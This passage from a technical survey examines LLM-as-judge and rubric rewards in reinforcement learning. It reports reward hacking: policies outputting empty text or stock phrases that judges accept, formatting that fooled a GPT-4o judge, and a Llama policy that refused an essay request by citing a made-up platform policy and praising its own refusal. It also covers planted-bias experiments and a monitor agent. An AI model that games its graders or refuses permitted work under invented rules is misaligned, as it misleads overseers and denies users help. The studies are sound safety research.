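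The large developers have published little about whether their language-model judges' scores are calibrated. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models trained with such judges, don't address this.

### What judges favour

Judges often favour an option because of its position in the prompt. When Agnihotri and Kapoor did not average over both orders of the options, their ordinary judge lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy on one benchmark and 8.8 on another, while the decision model lost at most 0.8. Averaging mostly fixes this bias, but it requires asking every question twice.

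Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may be better. In the same experiments, solutions grew about 25% longer whether the policy was trained on the calibrated reward or on the answer key, so growth in length alone is not evidence of reward hacking. Padding is a clearer case of it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a factuality reward whose main term counts every supported claim. True but irrelevant filler raised that reward in both training runs.

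Some judges may also prefer their own style. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, a Claude Haiku judge and then the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the same answers for unsupported additions. Sonnet's figure was higher than Haiku's for both models' answers, but the increase was larger for Haiku's own (from 0.25 to 0.56) than for a Llama model's (from 0.26 to 0.41). This could mean that Haiku judged its own writing more leniently, or just that the two models write differently. Most of the change probably came from the weaker judge being more lenient in general. The study's comparison of the two models also depended on the judge, since a narrow difference under Haiku disappeared under Sonnet.

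Language-model judges usually seem to err on the side of leniency. Gupta and Joshi report that one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a maths benchmark and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some err the other way, such as a maths reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi also cite a judge without reference answers whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. If the same happens during training, a judge catches a smaller share of mistakes as the policy improves.

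A judge grading assistants that answer from retrieved documents can do well on one criterion and badly on another. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and a GPT-5.4 judge both graded a university-policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. Their average grades for sticking to the retrieved text were nearly the same, at 1.63 from people and 1.67 from the judge. For correctness, the averages were 1.24 from people and 1.44 from the judge, and they agreed only slightly about which answers were correct. A reward for sticking to the text can't replace a reward for correctness, because an answer that copies an irrelevant passage sticks to the text perfectly. Such a reward can also penalise an assistant for honestly saying that it lacks information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tested RAGAS, a standard metric of this kind, which counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim.

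### Many rules at once

Judges also become more lenient when they have to check many rules together. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and also checked all 57 in one call. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 together.

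Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift of this kind, nearly always towards fewer violations. Many of the large shifts were in rules about style, such as being concise, but some were in rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, including one about preventing imminent harm.

Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict with the verdict implied by its separate checks, where breaking any rule counts as breaking the ruleset. The two verdicts differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of this increase may arise because more checks create more chances for a false alarm. If each check raised a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, 57 checks would raise at least one in 44% of conversations. The shifts in individual rules don't have this problem,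 but we can't tell from either comparison which verdict is right, because there is no answer key for how to apply the rules.

Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training a judge to match its own verdicts from separate checks helped, and so did rewriting the ruleset. A developer who checks all the rules in one call to save compute will probably get a more lenient reward than one who checks the same rules separately.

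### Panels of judges

An obvious remedy for one judge's errors is to take a vote among several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this with nine judges on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and the formula for the effective number of independent attempts in a group, applied to judges, gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

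The panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. No way of counting votes can recover the right answer on those items. Gupta and Joshi report that more sophisticated ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and nine independent judges.

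A panel can still remove errors that only one or two of its members make. Errors the members share matter more for training, because a policy that learns to exploit one gets the reward from the whole panel.

### Policies that learned to write almost nothing

Some judges accept responses that contain no answer at all. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), with responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6.0%. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer. When Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became one of these opening phrases. They also retrained a judge on responses cut off early and labelled as wrong, which lowered the acceptance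 rate to 0.1%, but they didn't test that judge by training a policy against it.

Li, Wu and Liu tested a retrained judge this way in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026). Gupta and Joshi report that with the original judge, which returned only yes or no, five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed. Most of the collapsed runs were producing empty outputs within about 170 steps.

GRPO can explain how fast this happens and why the policy doesn't recover. Suppose seven attempts at a hard problem fail and the judge accepts the eighth, which is empty. The empty attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. It's also much easier to repeat than a correct solution, and it works on every problem. Once all eight attempts are empty and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero, so the policy gets no signal to go back to solving problems.

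Retraining the judges on the text they had wrongly accepted cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. But the retrained judges still accepted newly found text of the same kind between 9% and 31% of the time.

Judges can also reward responses for looking like good answers. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an accidental case in a project on teaching models to abstain. With GPT-4o as the judge, a policy's score rose on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, even though the policy had not improved. Only 6.7% of the responses the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. It marked the rest correct because of their headers, bullet points, bold type and sections of "key context". The behaviour didn't return after the project switched to a simpler judge.

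A judge's errors can also do damage that is harder to notice than a collapse. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found such damage in 814 training runs that taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question, and the error did not spread to other questions. But one judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy trained on it refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal this.

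The judge's knowledge, however, barely carried over, adding about one corrected answer per hundred questions. Yue and Vance got the same reward under the answer key, without the blind spot, by rewarding the most common answer among the untrained model's samples.

### Reasoning judges

Judges that reason before they give a verdict are usually more accurate, so they might also be harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested this with a stronger judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, as the oracle. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its grades on about 164,000 responses. Some gave a grade immediately, while others learned to reason first, by imitating the stronger judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

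All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking them. Their grades from the training judge rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then declined. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline, and neither did a KL penalty.

With the reasoning judges, the grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. Their success had little to do with how well a judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b before training (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement):

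| Judge | Agreement | Policy's grades from gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

Judges that reasoned longer also produced better policies by this measure. A judge that wrote about 980 tokens per verdict did better than one that wrote 200, and one that wrote only 43 led to severe hacking. The reasoning judges took a lot of compute, running on as many GPUs as the training itself.

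The best policy trained with the reasoning judges, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, earned high grades by refusing requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it claimed that a platform policy prohibited writing essays, quoted this policy, which it had made up to fit the request, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues discovered this by reading more than 100 of the model's outputs, all of which followed this pattern. The grades alone would have suggested that the reasoning judges were a success. They had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the model learned this strategy late in training.

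The policy had learned to fool the oracle, gpt-oss-120b, as well as the judge it trained with. This may be because a judge trained to imitate the oracle's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so text that exploits the judge also works on the oracle. Policies that hacked the judge trained without that reasoning didn't fool the oracle, which is consistent with this explanation.

The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a baseline model's. On the creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy won 89.6% of comparisons, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3 among the models listed. It won only 39.1% on the harder prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, won 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the harder ones, about level with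 o3 on both. Its outputs added requirements that the user had never stated but that the response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real.

GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models from 2025, so newer judges or judges from other developers may not share this weakness. Two policies trained from Qwen models also did worse on Arena-Hard than the one trained from Llama. Still, the trick was hard to block. The grading instructions already contained rules against manipulative outputs, because Liu and colleagues had seen some in earlier tests. They rewrote the instructions several times to describe this exact pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

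## Scoring open-ended answers against a rubric

A rubric splits the grading of an open-ended answer, such as an essay, into criteria that the judge can check one by one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. A developer can then trace a low reward to particular criteria, and can give one more weight without changing the judge. A judge that instead gives a single grade, such as 7 out of 10, has to weigh accuracy, completeness, clarity and other qualities at once, and the grade doesn't show how it did so.

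Narrow questions also seem easier for weak judges. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges of different sizes on pairs of medical answers in which they had deliberately made one answer worse. Every judge picked the better answer more often when it had a rubric, and small judges improved the most.

### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. A common formula adds up the weights of the criteria that the attempt meets and divides by the total positive weight:

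$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rubric for a medical question has four criteria: advising the patient to seek emergency care (+5), asking about other medication (+3), using plain language (+2), and stating a wrong dose (−4). An attempt that advises emergency care in plain language but states a wrong dose gets $(5 + 2 - 4)/10 = 0.3$. If the judge misses the wrong dose, the reward is 0.7. The attempt would have earned the same without the mistake, so the reward doesn't train the policy to avoid it.

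Some versions of the formula, including the one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), give credit for each fault the attempt avoids and divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. The two rewards in the example would then be 0.5 and 0.79. Standard GRPO gives the same advantages with either version. All attempts at a task share one rubric, so switching versions only scales and shifts their rewards, and the advantage formula cancels both effects.

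What does matter is whether strengths can make up for failures. In a weighted sum, enough minor virtues can outweigh a serious mistake. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore mark some criteria as essential, and an attempt that fails any of these gets a reward of zero. They also use a program wherever a criterion allows it. For example, if the response must state a particular time, a language model extracts the time and a program compares it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct time, so it can't copy it. On questions about images, this method beat ordinary RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. (They picked the best checkpoint of each run using those same benchmarks, so both sets of scores are probably a little high.)

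A rubric also gives partial credit, which makes ties within a group less common. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. The share of groups with any variation in reward was only 6.5% with a right-or-wrong reward, but 44% with a mix of rubric scores and a graded measure of search results. More than half of the groups still had no variation and so produced no update.

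### Who writes the criteria

Experts presumably write the most trustworthy rubrics, but their time is expensive. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard needed much less expert time. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the explanations became a rubric with four weighted criteria. Before training, the team checked that a judge using this rubric agreed with held-out expert grades.

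One short rubric can be enough for a single kind of task like this. Gunjal and colleagues trained on a wide range of medical and scientific questions and found that a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than a separate rubric for each question. They used language models to write these rubrics from reference answers. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150 to avoid overcorrection. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 units, 4 for explaining why a partial correction is safer, and fewer for other details. Without the reference answer, the model writing the rubric would have to work out the safe dose itself.

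Gunjal and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, a fixed formula combined the verdicts. In another, which worked better, the judge read the whole rubric and chose a grade from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge that gave such a grade without a rubric, this raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test (both are relative gains). A smaller experiment on HealthBench compared different sources of rubrics:

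| Reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12. Writing the rubrics without reference answers therefore lowered the score by about 4 points. The loss depended on which model wrote the rubrics. o3-mini wrote the model rubrics in the table, and in a similar test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%.

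The HealthBench gains may overstate the improvement, because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the benchmark answers. A policy that had learned to write answers this judge scores highly, even when they weren't better, would do well on both. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions doesn't have this problem.

In these experiments, removing the criteria that describe faults to avoid left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write such criteria poorly because writing them requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

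Model-written rubrics can also omit what the task plainly requires. In *C2* (2026), people reviewed rubrics without knowing their origin and found that 17 of 80 lacked a key constraint when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote them before it was trained to write rubrics, compared with 8 of 80 after training. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the model look up facts, constraints and common mistakes for each question before it writes any criteria.

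### Rubrics in production models

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) discusses the use of rubrics in three large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2, though this use is only partly documented in public. Moonshot AI's page on Kimi K2 describes two uses. A judge checks simulated tool-use sessions against task rubrics and keeps the good ones as training data. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as research reports, the model judges its own outputs against rubrics during reinforcement learning.

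The report on *GLM-5* (2026) describes a coarser scheme with three dimensions: basic correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality. Rules, trained reward models and language-model judges contribute to the reward. The developers also use answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model outputs tends to produce verbose and formulaic writing.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train specialist models for different domains, then trains the final model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. Any rubric used to train a specialist therefore affects the final model only indirectly, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

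Better evidence comes from an experiment on a production model after its release. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that GLM 4.6, a 355-billion-parameter model, gained 11.4 points on held-out customer-support tasks after one pass of training with rubric rewards. It also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three tool-use benchmarks outside the training environment, so it had probably learned more than how to satisfy those particular rubrics.

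### When the judge misreads a criterion

In the example with the wrong dose, the attempt got 0.7 because the judge missed a fault that the rubric covered. This is a judge error. If the rubric had no criterion about doses, a perfect judge would also have given 0.7, and the mistake would be a specification error. Both errors produce the same reward, but a better judge can fix only the judge error.

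To measure the two separately, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Their oracle was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different developers and so are less likely to make the same mistakes. The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement with the training judge had to come from how the judges interpreted the criteria.

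Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the last check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend.

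The share of wrongly credited criteria may have risen because the policy had already made most of the real improvements within its reach, so more of its later gains came from the weak judge's mistakes. The policy need not have become better at fooling the judge, and the kinds of mistake barely changed during training. But its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of its run. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrongly credited criteria on medical questions.

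Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of a criterion's requirements. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that rubric writers could prevent some of these mistakes by putting only one requirement in each criterion. For example, one criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires the answer to use the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values correctly, and a judge could easily pass an answer that uses only two of the four.

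Judges differ widely in accuracy on hard cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, where balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85% (guessing would score 50%). *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines several judges and discards the attempts on which they disagree most, but the discarded attempts may include some where one judge correctly spotted a safety problem.

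A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how probable the same policy found those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, and a value near zero means that the policy already answers much as it would if given the rubric. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it did not show when to stop training.

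### When the rubric leaves something out

Using the strong judge mostly solved the first problem, which let Mahmoud and colleagues examine what remained. They had the same three panel models compare answers from the policy trained with the strong judge with answers from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

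The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training had improved one of them:

| Quality | Change after training |
| --- | --- |
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer can meet by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% was on criteria that require the judge to check that a claim is true or that something undesirable is absent. During training, the share of the first kind that the answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. The answers became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

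This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test more balanced rubrics. But it's plausible that listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can go wrong. This explanation also fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that model-written criteria for faults had no effect. Human authors don't avoid the problem entirely, since "containing" criteria also make up 76% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics. A rising HealthBench score can therefore reflect the same specification error, as it did here. The panel also preferred the trained model when it used HealthBench's rubrics, but preferred the untrained one when it judged without them.

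The panel may be wrong when it judges without a rubric. A model biased against long answers might underrate a thorough one, and a patient may need the extra information. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain by such a bias. A better judge reduced the loss in overall quality, which was more than twice as large with the weak judge on medical questions and about five times as large on scientific ones. But even in the best case, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without a rubric.

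### Planting a bias and waiting

In ordinary training runs, nobody knows in advance which of a judge's biases the policy will exploit, or exactly when it will start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to the reward. They added 0.5 to the normal rubric reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias separately, on general instructions (VerInstruct) and on HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the biased reward had diverged from the normal one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

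The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table compares how often good and bad answers had the feature during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means good answers had it more often. The last column gives the loss on a benchmark for the same kind of task, compared with a run without a planted bias.

| Training data | Bias | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Loss (points) |
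| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing | – | Never | – |
| HealthBench | Format | – | Never | – |

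The policy was generally quicker to exploit features that good answers also had. Wang and colleagues argue that normal training reinforces such a feature along with the good answer, whereas the normal reward works against a feature that occurs mostly in bad answers. They suspect that the policy never exploited two of the biases because they were too rare in that kind of answer for it to come across them, and that longer training might have changed this.

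The biases that took longest to exploit also did the most harm. Self-praise started last on both datasets and caused a drop of about 10 points each time, leaving the policy worse than before training. With only six cases this may be a coincidence, but a feature associated with bad answers would also be expected to make answers worse as it spreads. If the pattern holds, a run that looks fine after 400 steps may still develop its worst problem later.

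Real biases are likely to be subtler than a fixed bonus of 0.5, and they come in combinations. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 shifted the timing but not the overall pattern. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looked for hacking in the training logs, without access to the normal reward or the planted bias. It found all six cases, with an average timing error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six.

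### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can become outdated as the policy learns to meet its criteria and develops faults the rubric doesn't cover. Some methods therefore rewrite the rubric during training. Shan and Shao describe one of them, EvoLM, which builds pairs of better and worse responses from the policy's own outputs and favours rubrics that lead a frozen judge to score the better response well above the worse one. New criteria can thus target the policy's current mistakes.

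It is much less clear whether this prevents reward hacking. Shan and Shao report no measured results for self-rewriting rubrics, and they list several risks. When the rubric and the policy change together, they can reinforce each other's errors, and the criteria can drift away from what the designer wanted. The method still depends on a judge, whose biases can now affect the criteria as well as the verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues leave rubric updates during training to future work.

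Two simpler approaches don't use the policy's outputs to shape the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing faults in rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the policy can't keep optimising for the same list. This may reduce the benefit of exploiting any one criterion, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric. The paper's test for hacking counts the criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge marks as unmet. Because both judges use the same rubric, the count includes judge errors but misses flaws in the rubric itself.

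## Estimating the value of a partial attempt

A rubric can show which criteria an answer met, but not which steps helped. Measuring a step's contribution requires a score for an unfinished attempt. The *value* of a partial attempt is the average final reward if the policy continued from there. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value is the chance of success. A step's contribution is the value just after it minus the value just before it.

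Value depends on the policy as well as on the text. The same half-finished proof might have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one, and the value changes as the model learns.

### Restarting from the cut

The direct way to estimate the value of a partial attempt is Monte Carlo estimation, where the policy finishes the attempt several times from that point and the estimate is the average reward. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed after step one but only 2 of 8 succeed after step two, the estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25, so step two lowered the estimate by 0.5.

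With $K$ continuations and a true value of $p$, the standard error of an estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. For eight continuations, it can reach 0.18. In the example, it is about 0.15 for each value and 0.22 for the difference between them. A drop of 0.5 is therefore probably real, but a drop of 0.1 could not be distinguished from noise. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used such estimates in training. A language model can resume from the middle of an attempt if it is given the partial text as input, which few other reinforcement learning environments allow. VinePPO samples nine continuations from the end of each reasoning step and uses the change in estimated value over the step as the advantage for every token in it. On two sets of maths problems, models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters reached higher accuracy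 with VinePPO than with PPO or GRPO. Each iteration took up to five times as long as with PPO for the small model and up to twice as long for the larger one, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the total time on the small model and two-thirds on the larger one.

Singh and colleagues, whose reward also relied on restarts, found that their method fell far behind plain GRPO at equal compute. This is compatible with VinePPO's speed-up, which is relative to PPO, a method that also has to train a critic. Restarts also waste some compute. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so most of the continuations are used to measure differences close to zero.

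### Value critics

A value critic predicts the value from the text, so it needs no continuations. It is usually a copy of the policy or of a reward model, with an output layer that returns one number at each token. Training minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the reward $R$ that the attempt eventually earned:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat V(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

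Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the attempt up to token $t$, $\hat V$ is the critic's prediction, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

PPO converts these predictions to advantages with a method called generalised advantage estimation. If the only reward comes at the end, each token changes the prediction by $\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$, with $R$ in place of $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ at the last token. The advantage is a weighted sum of the current change and all later ones:

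$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The constant $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 before a token and 0.7 after it, and the attempt succeeds ($R = 1$). With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is just the immediate change in the prediction, +0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, or +0.4.

The choice of $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. At $\lambda = 1$, an error in $\hat V(s_t)$ shifts the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount, so it adds noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update. However, the advantage is very noisy because $R$ also reflects everything that happened after the token. A lower $\lambda$ reduces this noise, but the advantage then includes the critic's errors about later text, which depend on the token the policy chose and so can bias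 the update. For example, if the critic overrates attempts that contain "let me verify", the policy gets credit for writing it. Value estimates serve only as a baseline when $\lambda = 1$, so the argument in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) that this role makes them resist reward hacking strictly applies only in that case.

GRPO dropped the critic mainly to save resources. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for the critic and its optimiser at 112 GB. Tan, Yang and colleagues (*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) add that critics can make training unstable and have high bias on long tasks with a single final reward. GRPO's group average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value only before the attempt begins, but GRPO applies it to every token, even after the attempt has gone badly wrong.

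Many critics also estimated values poorly. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared one critic's predictions with values estimated from 256 continuations per step. The predictions became more accurate during training, but by the end only 65% were within 0.05 of the estimated value. For most of the run, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet the critics in these experiments looked well trained by the standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in the rewards.

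*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) offers a likely explanation called value flattening, in which critics can tell one response from another but miss how the value changes within a response. A critic can presumably explain much of the variance just by recognising which problems are hard, and GRPO's group average captures this difficulty without a second network. *SPPO* (2026) plotted a critic's predictions on ten random problems, and the curves for right and wrong attempts generally overlapped until the last few tokens. In some examples in *TPPO* (2026), the critic predicted a rise in value where continuations showed a fall, or the reverse.

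### Repairing the critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, attributed PPO's failure on long reasoning tasks partly to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model is trained to score only complete responses and tends to give incomplete ones low scores, so its score rises as a response gets longer, regardless of content. Each rise counts as progress and is credited to the tokens before it, so the earliest tokens get the most credit. In their runs, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. Their remedy is to train the critic on responses from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning begins.

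The other habit was to set $\lambda$ to 0.95 when computing the critic's training targets. The final reward's contribution to these targets then shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end. Only 0.6% of it is left 100 tokens back, and these attempts can run to thousands of tokens. Yuan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic and kept 0.95 for the policy. Changing both habits raised the score on AIME problems from 5.6 to 49.0.

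*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built on this with seven changes to PPO, some of which concern exploration rather than the critic. The survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) explains that one of the seven adjusts $\lambda$ to the length of the response. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, VAPO beat both GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found Yuan and colleagues' changes insufficient and has the critic reason in writing before it gives a value. *TPPO* (2026) trains the critic to follow changes in value along a response. *S3AC* (2026) also uses the critic to select training problems, and reports tests on models of up to 397 billion parameters. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports stable training for 200 to 300 updates on coding, maths and search tasks, where other versions of PPO, including VAPO, frequently collapsed late in training.

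### Adding step rewards without changing the goal

Developers can also add scores for partial attempts to the reward itself, but this may change what the policy learns to do. If the reward at each step were the attempt's current value, an attempt that stayed at 0.75 for ten steps would earn 7.5 in total, far more than the reward for a right answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses like this can favour longer attempts.

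Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe form in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They add a reward for each move from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The *potential* $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, though language-model training usually sets it to 1. Suppose the potential is 0.5 at the start of a problem, 0.75 after step one and 0.25 after step two, where the attempt ends. The steps earn +0.25 and −0.5. If finished attempts have a potential of zero, the ending adds −0.25, for a total of −0.5. Every other attempt at this problem also gets −0.5 in total, because the intermediate potentials cancel. The added rewards therefore can't change which policy is best, and returning to an earlier state earns nothing overall. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without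 further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward can change which policy is best, unless it only rescales the original reward.

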